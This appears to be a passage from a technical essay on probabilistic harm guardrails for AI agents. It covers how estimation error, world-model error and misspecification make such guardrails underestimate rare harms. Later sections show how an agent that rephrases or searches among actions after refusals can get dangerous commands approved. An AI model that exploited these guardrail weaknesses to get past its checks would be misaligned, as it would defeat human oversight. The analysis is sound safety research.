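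Khosravi proposes to keep testing during deployment. He objects that existing online methods limit only the long-run average error rate, so errors can still be very frequent for a week. For each candidate threshold, his method tracks a quantity that would not be expected to grow if the error rate at that threshold were above the limit. If the quantity becomes large, the method certifies the threshold. This is the stock-price argument from Proposition 4.2, with observed errors in place of theories. The certificate is meant to hold at every moment and for one particular deployment, even if the model keeps learning. Khosravi designed the method for models trained on tasks with verifiable answers, where labels should arrive quickly.

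### Late labels, missing labels and harm nobody can repeat

Labels for harm are slower to arrive and less reliable. A customer may not notice that a file was deleted until she prepares her tax return. If only one loss in five is discovered before the operator counts them, zero recorded losses over $n$ commands supports an upper limit of $15/n$ on the loss rate instead of $3/n$, and the operator may not know that proportion. She can wait longer before counting, but the agent may have been replaced by then.

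Some labels record judgements about actions, not outcomes. For Phone-Harm, the benchmark that accompanies CORA, people marked individual steps as harmful, much as GPT-4 judged buggy code. The marks don't record whether a user lost money. A conformal limit based on them uses the same mathematics, but it holds for what annotators call harmful, so the result is closer to an output probability than to $h^*$.

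Simulation has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and found that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test harness imitates the environment accurately and whether the test oracle judges each result correctly. An operator who runs 3 million commands on simulated servers with simulated customers gets a precise limit on the rate of harm in the simulation. Because the simulation is a world model, this is a limit on $p_\theta$.

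A guardrail also leaves blocked commands unlabeled, because nobody learns what they would have done. This matters less if the operator only wants to make the guardrail stricter, because the formula for $\hat\tau$ counts harmful actions with scores below the candidate threshold, and the guardrail has already let those through. To loosen the guardrail, she needs outcomes for commands that it now blocks, and she can get them only by running some of them.

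If the harm is lost files, she might accept some losses and try the commands on machines with good backups, although backups change the probability she wants to measure. If the harm is a catastrophe, no number of trials is acceptable. She could count near misses instead, as safety engineers often do, but she would then need a model of how near misses lead to catastrophes.

Bengio and colleagues contrast their bound with methods in which an agent explores to gain information, and aim for guarantees "without relying on potentially harmful exploration". Their guardrail can block a command that nobody has run if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm from it. A method based only on outcomes has no data on that command until somebody runs it.

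## Why an exact estimate keeps every error of the world model

If nobody has run a command yet, any estimate of its risk has to come from a model. It seems sensible to compute the model's estimate as accurately as possible, and the methods for this have become very good. People use the same methods to estimate output probability and harm probability, which makes the two easier to confuse.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. Wu and Hilton correctly call it a more advanced version of their own importance sampling, which estimates how often a model produces a rare output. Bengio and colleagues are also right to cite the paper among the tools that could help estimate a posterior over theories of the world.

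### One algorithm for rare outputs and for posteriors

The method starts with a language model $p_0$ that writes a text $s$, and a function $\phi$ that scores the finished text. Together they define a target distribution:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{p_0(s)\,\phi(s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s p_0(s)\,\phi(s).$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 1 for texts that contain a forbidden command and 0 for all others. Then $Z$ is the probability that the model outputs a forbidden text on that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the distribution of the forbidden texts. Now suppose we change only $\phi$. Each text $s$ describes how a server might be set up, and $\phi(s)$ is the likelihood of an observation, such as a deleted file reappearing, given that set-up. Then $p_0$ is a prior over set-ups, $\sigma$ is the posterior, and $Z$ is the probability of the observation.

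Sequential Monte Carlo estimates $Z$ by writing many texts in parallel:

1. Extend each partial text by one token.
2. Give each text a weight according to how much more promising it has become.
3. Copy texts with high weights and drop texts with low ones.
4. At the end, multiply together the average weights from all the steps.

The second step is difficult because $\phi$ only scores finished texts. Zhao and colleagues therefore train "twist functions", which estimate the score a partial text will get on average once $p_0$ has finished it. For forbidden commands, the ideal twist function is the probability that the model will go on to write one.

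Poor twists make the estimate noisy but not biased. If the sampler draws directly from $\sigma$, every sample has a weight of exactly $Z$, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

"Unbiased" and "exact" here describe how the estimate relates to $p_0$. Zhao and colleagues also check their method relative to $p_0$. They compute a lower and an upper bound on $\ln Z$, each valid on average, that converge to the true value as the number of texts grows. The upper bound requires an exact sample from $\sigma$, which is hard to get for a posterior. One way to get one is to have the model write a text and then generate an observation from it, which makes the text an exact posterior sample for that observation. But this works only for observations the model itself generated. A sampler can therefore pass the check even if $p_0$ describes real servers badly.

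### Three gaps between the estimate and the truth

Let $\hat p$ be the number that the guardrail computes for a command and $p_\theta$ the probability that the trained world model implies. Let $p_B$ be the probability of harm under the exact posterior, averaged over all the theories considered, and $p^*$ the true probability. The total error then splits into three terms:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{p^*} \;=\; \ln\frac{\hat p}{p_\theta} \;+\; \ln\frac{p_\theta}{p_B} \;+\; \ln\frac{p_B}{p^*}.$$

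The split is an identity, since the intermediate quantities cancel. It is useful because different resources shrink different terms.

| Term | The gap it measures | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln(\hat p/p_\theta)$ | between the estimate and the trained model | more samples, or a better sampler |
| $\ln(p_\theta/p_B)$ | between the trained model and the exact posterior | more computation in training |
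| $\ln(p_B/p^*)$ | between the exact posterior and the world | more data, and an adequate set of theories |

The first term is the estimation error, and the other two add up to the model error. The logarithms measure error by ratios, which suits rare harms. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) point out in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* that relative error is usually what matters for rare events.

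The terms can also have opposite signs and cancel. If a noisy estimate is twice $p_\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is half of $p^*$, the guardrail has the right number by accident, and more samples will make the estimate too low by moving it toward $p_\theta$.

Engineers who test robots in simulation face the same problem. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) includes a separate error term for the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in real use. It calls this term challenging to calculate and control, because information about the real system is limited and the difference has many sources.

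### A hundredfold error that sampling cannot remove

Suppose a command has a true probability of $10^{-4}$ of destroying something a customer needs, but the world model assigns it a probability of $10^{-6}$. The guardrail blocks any command whose estimated risk is above $10^{-5}$. It ought to block this one, because the true risk is above that threshold.

The operator first tries plain sampling. She has the world model simulate what follows the command, over and over, and counts the simulated losses. With $n$ of these simulated runs, or rollouts, the relative standard error of her estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p_\theta}$. To bring it down to 10% she needs

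$$n \approx \frac{100}{p_\theta} = 10^8$$

rollouts. Importance sampling may need far fewer. If the replacement distribution made one rollout in ten a loss and gave every loss the same weight, about 900 rollouts would be enough.

Either way, the estimate comes out near $10^{-6}$ and the guardrail approves the command. The operator can attach a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, which is correct for the world model's probability. If the agent runs a million such commands, she expects about one loss but gets about 100.

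A worse sampler would do slightly better here. With only 50,000 plain rollouts, there is about a 5% chance of at least one simulated loss, and a single loss puts the estimate at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, above the threshold. The crude guardrail therefore blocks the dangerous command one time in twenty, by luck, while the precise one practically never does. (This isn't a reason to use a crude sampler, which would just as often block a command whose true risk was one in a million.)

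*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) estimates the frequency of extreme heat waves in PlaSim, a climate model of intermediate complexity. A fast AI emulator forecasts which simulations are heading for a heat wave, and the algorithm concentrates computation on those. This gives accurate statistics with up to about 100 times less computation than direct simulation. Accuracy is measured against very long runs of PlaSim itself, which is the right standard for a sampler but doesn't test whether heat waves on Earth are as frequent as those in PlaSim.

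*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses 10,560 simulated years of weather from an emulator trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A once-in-a-thousand-years storm should appear about ten times in that span, so the sampling error on its frequency is around 30%. The emulator also produces extremes outside the range of its training data, and ERA5 has no record to compare them with. The paper focuses on the statistical method, and according to the paper, its results should remain relevant for improved emulators.

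### What computation alone can achieve

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the 2024 paper, Bengio writes optimistically that with more computation, estimators can converge "towards the true Bayesian posteriors". He adds that this requires "only" unlimited compute, not unlimited data. This kind of guardrail might therefore become safer as computers become more powerful, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse.

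The convergence claim is correct, but "true" there refers to the posterior. Computation removes the first two terms of the split and leaves the third.

Suppose the operator considers two theories about her servers. Under theory A, a certain kind of command destroys something with probability $10^{-6}$, and under theory B with probability $10^{-4}$. Her prior is 99% on A and 1% on B. B is true, but none of the 10,000 commands in her records caused a loss, which has a 37% chance under B. The exact posterior on B is then 0.37%, and the exact posterior average is

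$$p_B = 0.0037 \times 10^{-4} + 0.9963 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If the trained model gives $10^{-6}$ and the sampler overshoots by 10%, the three terms are

$$0.095 - 0.315 - 4.290 = -4.510,$$

which means that the estimate is about 91 times too low. With unlimited computation the first two terms vanish, and the estimate is still about 73 times too low and far below the threshold.

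More data would help, but only because B is one of the two theories. After 30,000 commands with three losses, the number expected under B, the posterior on B would be 99.8% and $p_B$ would be almost exactly $10^{-4}$. If the highest risk in any of her theories were $10^{-6}$, $p_B$ could never exceed that, however many losses she recorded.

Bengio and colleagues propose using a pessimistic theory instead of the average, which would address the case with 10,000 harmless commands. With $\alpha$ set to 0.001, theory B would still be in the plausible set, and the guardrail would use its figure of $10^{-4}$ and block the command. This defence also works only if B is on the list of theories. Bengio's hope that computation will help is reasonable to the extent that the first two terms are larger than the third. For rare harms, the third may well be larger, because the records contain few or no examples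 of them.

### Why training hardly notices the error

Developers usually train probabilistic models to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. One might expect this training to correct a probability that is wrong by a factor of 100.

Consider 10,000 commands with a true risk of $10^{-4}$. On average, one of them causes a loss. For that one, a model that said $10^{-4}$ has a log loss of 9.2, and a model that said $10^{-6}$ has a log loss of 13.8, so the second model pays 4.6 more. For each of the other 9,999 commands the second model does slightly better, by about 0.0001, because it was more confident that nothing would happen. On average, the second model's extra loss per command is

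$$p^* \ln\frac{p^*}{p_\theta} + (1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-p_\theta} \approx 0.00036 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 51.3% chance of heads pays about the same penalty per toss. If only one training query in a thousand concerns such commands, the average loss over the whole training set changes by less than one part in a million of a nat.

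If the model underestimates a small risk $p^*$ by a factor of $k$, the extra loss is approximately $p^*(\ln k - 1 + 1/k)$. This loss is proportional to $p^*$ but grows only roughly with the logarithm of $k$. Underestimating the risk by a factor of a million would add only about 0.0013 nats here, and the same ratio would add a thousandth of that for a harm a thousand times rarer.

Wu and Hilton avoided this problem when scoring their estimators by using the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate a hundred times too low gets a loss of 94. A developer could in principle train a world model with this type of loss too, but that would not supply the missing examples. If 10,000 commands each have a true risk of $10^{-4}$, there is a 37% chance that none of them causes harm, and training on them would then push the predicted risk towards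 zero.

The extra log loss is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the model's. Atar and colleagues explain that the standard way of turning a bound on relative entropy into a bound on probabilities works for ordinary events but is not useful for rare ones. They instead use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can put much more weight on large ratios between two distributions. If the operator knows how large this divergence can be, their inequality bounds the true probability of a rare event in terms of the model's probability. A low training loss does not show how large the divergence can be, because the loss can be low even when the ratios are very large on events that hardly ever occur.

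Models used for planning have a related problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, cites research on "objective mismatch" which found that a model's likelihood on single steps need not correlate with how well a controller performs using the model. The survey adds that good average calibration doesn't show that a model is calibrated on rare hazards or on the plans a planner selects.

Selection can greatly raise the chance that an underestimate gets a dangerous operation approved. Suppose an agent can phrase the same operation in 20 ways, each with a true risk of $10^{-4}$. For each phrasing, independently, the world model has a 95% chance of estimating the risk about right and a 5% chance of underestimating it by a factor of 100. If the guardrail approves only the underestimated phrasings, an agent that tries again after each refusal will get one approved with probability $1 -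 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even if it has no intention to deceive.

### How small errors become large ones

A modest error in the world model can make the estimated probability of a rare event wrong by a factor of 100. Suppose a server loses data when its load rises more than 4.75 units above average, and the model assumes that the load follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Under this model, the probability of loss is $10^{-6}$. If the true standard deviation is 1.28 units, the probability is $10^{-4}$. The 28% error in the spread would hardly affect forecasts for an ordinary day, but it makes the estimated probability of loss 100 times too low.

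Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how strongly a rare event's probability depends on the parameters of a model. They write that researchers have rarely addressed the question, despite a large literature on simulating rare events. Their index is the relative change in the probability $P$ per unit change in a parameter $\theta$:

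$$S = \frac{d}{d\theta}\ln P_\theta(A).$$

In the server example, let $\theta$ be the average load. For the one-in-a-million event, $S$ is about 5, so raising the average by a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the probability of loss by about 1.6. For an event with a 50% chance, $S$ is only about 0.8.

Computing the index directly requires a good sampler for each rare event, so Dupuis and colleagues look for an upper limit that covers all events of a given rarity. The familiar limit, based on Fisher information, grows as $P^{-1/2}$. In the example, the actual value is 5. The familiar limit is 1,000, which is too high to be useful, while their limit is about 5.3. An analyst can use their limit to find out which parameters need to be known accurately, but still needs data to find out how far off those parameters are.

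Errors also multiply when harm requires several things to go wrong in succession. Suppose a command destroys a customer's work only if six safeguards fail one after another. Each fails 20% of the time, given that the ones before it have failed, but the world model puts each failure at 10%. The true and the predicted probabilities are

$$0.2^6 = 6.4 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

The six errors by a factor of 2 multiply to an error by a factor of 64, so the guardrail with the threshold of $10^{-5}$ approves a command it should block.

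A factor-of-2 error at a single step is easy to find. In 100 trials of the first safeguard, the operator would see about 20 failures where the model predicted 10. The later safeguards are harder to check because the earlier ones stop most commands. Only one command in 3,125 reaches the sixth, so observing it 100 times in normal operation would take more than 300,000 commands. She would do better to test each safeguard separately, as long as it fails in the test as often as it does after the earlier ones have failed.

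The factor of 64 assumes that all six errors go in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel, and the typical overall error would be a factor of about 5. But errors in one world model often have a common cause. If the training data came mostly from well-run servers, the model will probably overestimate how well every safeguard works.

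In a long rollout, the model predicts each state from the one it predicted before, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes this accumulation inside the model from what happens once the agent acts, when an action based on a wrong prediction changes the real state and therefore the next real observation. For the second kind, *Physical AI* (2026) reports a result by Ross and Bagnell that an agent that imitates an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step can accumulate an extra loss of order $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, where the loss at each step is at most 1. The agent has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and after it may spend up to $T$ steps in situations that its training never covered. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1, but $T^2\epsilon$ is 10.

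New observations can keep some of the world model's errors out of the estimate. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies a safety filter with two learned parts: a model that predicts the next state and a function that estimates how safe a state is. Prediction errors can make the filter too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. The paper proposes a system that compares predictions with real observations during operation, estimates the current prediction error, and adjusts the safety estimate to account for it. This uses data to reduce model error, as the split requires. It should work best when danger builds up over several steps, because the mismatch then has time to appear before the harm occurs, which it does not when a single command deletes a directory.

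### The chance that the whole calculation is wrong

The operator may not know of any particular error in her world model. She can still ask how likely it is to contain one.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this question to scientific reports about catastrophes. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let $r$ be the reported risk, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $u$ the risk of catastrophe if it is. The probability $P$ that readers want is then

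$$P = (1-f)\,r + f\,u.$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of $10^{-9}$. The argument looks solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The result is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Calculating the $10^{-9}$ to more decimal places would not noticeably change the result.

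An argument can fail in its theory, in the model derived from the theory, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo as an example of a failure in the model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Even with exact arithmetic, that model would have predicted the wrong yield.

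An exact estimator rules out only errors of calculation. If the theory, the model and the calculation each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, a perfect calculation would reduce the overall chance of at least one from about 0.3% to 0.2%.

Physicists have met this problem in practice. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, one analysis put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance that something in it is wrong. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark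 and Bostrom noticed and corrected this. Their corrected limit was even lower, at $10^{-12}$ per year, but it depends on further assumptions that could themselves be wrong. One physicist spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for the later Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but hardly any argument about the real world can be reliable enough to support such a number.

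When the calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it raises the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt could just as well lower the estimate, but only for moderate probabilities.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. One reply is that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. Where a mechanism exists, a second, independent argument for safety can reduce the remaining doubt, because both arguments would have to fail.

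Ord and colleagues admit that $u$, the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest quantity to estimate. The one in a thousand in their example is an illustration, so the resulting $10^{-6}$ is not a measurement. The formula is more useful for working out how much confidence in the argument a low figure requires. Suppose the operator thinks that if her world model is wrong about a command, the command has a 1% chance of causing a loss. For the overall risk to stay below $10^{-5}$ when the model's estimate is $10^{-6}$, the chance that the model is wrong about this command must be below about 1 in 1,100. Seeing a few thousand harmless commands of other kinds would not give her that much confidence.

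### What exactness is good for

Removing estimation error is still useful. If losses are more frequent than the guardrail predicted, an operator with an exact estimate knows that the error comes from the world model, and she doesn't need to spend money on more rollouts.

Exact estimates also make the world model easier to refute. Suppose she knows that $p_\theta$ is $10^{-6}$ and then observes 30,000 commands. If the model is right, the chance of at least one loss is 3%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.04%. If the true risk is $10^{-4}$, these chances are 95% and 80%, so she will probably find out that the model is wrong. Now suppose she has only 65,000 plain rollouts without a simulated loss. This result is compatible with any $p_\theta$ up to about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. At that value, the chance of at least one loss in 30,000 commands is 75%, so she could not tell whether a loss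 contradicted the model.

For harms too rare or terrible to observe, Ord and colleagues suggest testing the same argument's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. A world model that gives the probability of losing a whole database should also give the probability of losing a single file, which the operator can check against her records. If the estimate for single files is wrong, she has good reason to distrust the model, though an accurate estimate wouldn't prove that the model is right about databases.

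After the operator finds a discrepancy, she still has to find its source. *Physical AI* sorts the differences between simulation and reality by source and notes that each needs a different remedy. If the simulated consequences of actions are in doubt, engineers can send the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the real machine and compare the responses. The operator could do this with a spare server. Other discrepancies come from sensor data, situations missing in training, or the definition of success. A simulator may count a part as correctly inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, a simulation of the file server might count a backup as good because the file exists, without checking whether anyone can restore it. More accurate sampling cannot reveal this last kind of mistake, because every rollout uses the same definition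 of success.

For some questions, an exact estimate is enough. Wu and Hilton did not need a world model in their experiment because they wanted to know about the language model's own behaviour. The second and third terms of the split do not arise, and an estimate within 10% of the model's output probability is within 10% of the truth. The same holds for a developer who wants to know how often her agent will issue a destructive command on a fixed and known mix of tasks. If she then multiplies that frequency by a world model's 30% chance of loss to get a rate of harm, every error in the 30% carries over to that rate.

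## Whether caution across many theories protects against a wrong model

An operator who distrusts her world model's 30% estimate could consult several models and act on the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that does this with theories. The approach works well when the theories make different mistakes. If each of ten theories independently had an even chance of underestimating a risk, the highest of the ten estimates would be too low about once in a thousand cases.

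However, theories built from the same records tend to share mistakes. Suppose the operator's three plausible theories put the chance that a command destroys something at 1, 3 and 8 in a million. The guardrail blocks anything above 10 in a million, so it approves the command even on the highest estimate. But the true probability is 100 in a million. The estimates are too low because all three theories assume that administrators can restore the backups, which is false on some servers. The records contain no evidence against that assumption, and adding more theories that share it would probably not help.

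Experience corrects the problem less than one might expect. Say the operator starts with equal priors, runs 100,000 such commands and sees ten losses. The posterior favours the theory that gives a loss probability of 8 in a million over the next best by about 11,000 to 1. Yet under that theory, the chance of ten or more losses would be only about one in 70 million. Bayesian updating compares theories only with each other, so the posterior doesn't reveal that all of them fit badly, and the guardrail keeps approving the command.

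Economists distinguish ambiguity from model misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines ambiguity as uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming that one of them is. Under misspecification, the decision maker no longer assumes this. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) studies people who use a set of models but fear that none is correct, and it separates their aversion to this possibility from their aversion to ambiguity. Taking the highest estimate in the plausible set addresses only ambiguity.

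A guardrail could respond to misspecification by also allowing for unlisted theories that are close to a listed one. In the example, the truth is only 0.00016 nats of relative entropy per command from the theory that gives a risk of 8 in a million, so a small allowance would cover it. But nobody knows how large the allowance should be, and estimates of rare harm are very sensitive to it. An allowance of 0.01 nats would include risks as high as about 1,600 in a million even around the theory that gives 1 in a million, so the guardrail would block every command of this kind.

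### Realizability and the charge of circularity

The propositions in the 2024 paper assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 note on the paper, criticizes this assumption. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The note therefore carries no authority, but readers can judge its arguments on their merits.

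According to the note, the guarantee is circular. It depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the system's theories correctly describes the world in every detail relevant to harm. For a system that acts in open-ended settings, verifying this assumption amounts to verifying the world model, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

The charge is somewhat too strong, because realizability requires only that one of the theories is right, not that anyone knows which. Before checking, an operator can be sure that a server either keeps snapshots or doesn't. In the exploding bandit, the 1,024 lists covered every possibility by construction. On a real server, though, "snapshots or no snapshots" leaves out snapshots that nobody can restore. To be confident that her list of possibilities is complete, the operator has to know all the ways data can disappear, and that knowledge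 is most of what a good world model would contain.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply by putting programs of any length on the list. They argue from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any computation that follows a definite procedure, that every known scientific model could be expressed as a program. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) compares a prior that rules nothing out to Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken", and explains that a Bayesian wants such a prior because the posterior cannot concentrate on a point outside the prior's support.

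This is a good answer for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, but it is harder to apply to a real system. The 2026 paper counts a causal model as correct only if conditioning the prior on it gives exactly the true distribution, so a nearly correct model does not qualify. The trained system also can't examine every program. Instead, a learned component called the "Explainer" proposes a few possible explanations for each question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. If neither component has learned to account for a certain kind of failure, a prior that is positive in theory does not help.

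One of Bengio's co-authors largely accepted the practical side of this criticism in an online forum, when introducing Bengio's blog post about the 2024 paper. The co-author expected readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, replied "yes, I think so", and described the goal as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety. On this reading, realizability is a premise that developers must support with evidence. They can do so fairly well for lost files, where ten losses in 100,000 commands would refute all three theories, but not for catastrophes, because they can't let catastrophes happen in order to count them.

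### What remains when the true theory is missing

The note also claims that if realizability fails, the bound says nothing and there is "no graceful degradation". The 2024 paper contains a remark that partly answers this. If the data are independent and the true theory $\tau^*$ is not on the list, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of listed theories with the smallest relative entropy to it. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior then settles on this set:

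$$P(\mathcal{T} \mid Z_{1:t}) \to 1.$$

Results of this kind are standard in statistics. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of what happens to the posterior under a wrong model, in 1966. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed that, in much larger classes of models, the posterior concentrates near the points of smallest relative entropy, and described how fast. With a short list of theories, the closest one to the truth eventually gets nearly all the posterior probability, because each observation changes the log odds between two theories, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies to the truth.

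The remark concerns the posterior and not the harm bound, but the argument for Proposition 3.3 carries over. If a single theory $\tau^\circ$ is closest, it takes the place of the true theory in that argument, and the guardrail's cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ eventually satisfies

$$h_{\tau^\circ}(x,y) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x,y).$$

The operator therefore has a fallback, but it bounds the harm that the closest theory predicts, not the true harm. If she knew that the closest theory never underestimates harm by more than a factor of 2, she could double the guardrail's estimate to get a valid bound on the true harm. In the three-theory example, the closest theory's estimate is too low by a factor of 12.5.

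Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the posterior converges to the closest theory only under more assumptions than the usual one about the prior. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a result by Grünwald and Langford in which there are so many bad theories that the posterior keeps most of its weight on a bad one forever, although which one keeps changing.

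The same paper has a simple two-theory example that is easy to adapt to the file server. A command has a 20% chance of causing loss under theory A and an 80% chance under theory B. The true chance is 50%, so both theories are equally wrong. Each loss multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4, and each harmless outcome divides them by 4. After 100 commands, the numbers of losses and harmless outcomes typically differ by about ten, which shifts the odds by a factor of about $4^{10}$, or roughly a million. The operator will therefore often be nearly certain of one theory, even though neither is better than the other.

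This can defeat the plausible set. With equal priors and $\alpha = 0.001$, there is a 31% chance that B is outside the set after 100 commands, and the guardrail then uses A's 20% for a command that causes loss half the time. If B were true, Proposition 4.2 would limit the chance of its ever dropping out to about 0.2%. That protection came from the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't grow on average. B is not true here, and the reciprocal of its posterior starts at 2 and averages

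$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{0.8} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{0.2} = 3.125$$

after one command.

The 2024 paper makes no equivalent remark about data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives sufficient conditions for the posterior to converge for such data even when all hypotheses are wrong. It also discusses the advantages of predicting with a combination of wrong models. For instance, an equal mixture of A and B predicts exactly 50%.

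### Why the closest theory can be wrong about harm

Relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts all the data, and rare harm makes up very little of the data. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) notes that the "best" parameter by this measure may differ from the one the researcher is interested in.

Suppose that each record on the server states whether a command caused a loss and whether a routine job finished on time. The true probability of a loss is $10^{-4}$, and 52% of jobs finish on time. Theory C has the right probability of loss but predicts that 50% of jobs finish on time. Theory D is right about the jobs but puts the probability of loss at $10^{-6}$. C's error about jobs gives it a KL divergence from the truth of 0.0008 nats per record. D's hundredfold error about losses gives it a divergence of only 0.00036 nats per record, so D is closer to the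 truth by this measure.

After 30,000 commands, the operator has seen three losses, as expected. The record of losses favours C by about 50,000 to 1, but the record of routine jobs favours D by about 27 billion to 1, so the combined evidence favours D by about 500,000 to 1. In the earlier example, three losses in 30,000 commands were enough to identify the right theory only because the two theories agreed about everything else. The operator could leave the routine jobs out of the calculation, but a posterior over complete theories of the world includes every one of them as evidence.

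### When a language model supplies the likelihood

So far, this section has assumed that the operator computes each theory's likelihood correctly. But if the theories are written in ordinary language, there may be no formula for the likelihood. A system could instead use the probability that a language model assigns to a record when given the theory. Bengio and colleagues cite research on Bayesian inference with language models as a possible way of obtaining the posterior, especially when the prior knowledge is contained in a pretrained model.

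The number that the language model returns is an output probability. It may depend on how somebody phrased the theory, or on how often similar sentences occurred together in the training text. Suppose that for this reason the model gives each record 1% too much probability under theory A compared with theory B. That is a bias of 0.01 nats per record, and over 1,000 records it multiplies the odds in favour of A by

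$$e^{0.01 \times 1{,}000} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

After 2,000 records, the systematic error changes the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million, and more data makes this worse. Errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically changing the odds by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 records.

Real evidence about rare harm is too weak to offset the bias. If B is true and gives a risk of $10^{-4}$, while A gives $10^{-6}$, each command provides an average of 0.00036 nats in favour of B, about a twenty-eighth of the bias. About nine times in ten, 1,000 commands cause no loss, and the computed odds then favour A by around 24,000 to 1. If both theories started at 50%, a plausible set with $\alpha = 0.0001$ excludes B in those cases. Realizability holds because the true theory is on the list with a large prior, but the guarantee fails because it also requires the right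 likelihoods.

In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor from scratch rather than from a pretrained language model. This should keep it from inheriting some habits of wording, but it can still have systematic errors.

A common remedy for misspecified likelihoods is to temper them, which means raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\, P(D \mid \tau)^{\eta}.$$

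With $\eta = 0.1$, 1,000 records count as 100, and the bias changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 instead of 22,000. Tempering suits the plausible set because it keeps more theories in the set for longer. In the example with the 20% and 80% theories, B would almost never have dropped out after 100 commands. But tempering weakens genuine evidence by the same factor, and with 10,000 records the bias again changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. Tempering also can't add a missing theory, so the command would still pass under the three theories that share a mistake about backups.

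### An agent that searches for underestimates

A guardrail with fairly good estimates can still approve many dangerous actions if it has enough of them to judge. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions, each with a true harm probability of $10^{-3}$. The natural logarithm of the guardrail's estimate differs from the true value by a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, independently for each action. The guardrail approves an action if the estimate is below $10^{-5}$, which requires an error below $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. The expected number of approvals is

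$$1{,}000 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.6}{2}\right) \approx 1{,}000 \times 0.0107 \approx 11,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

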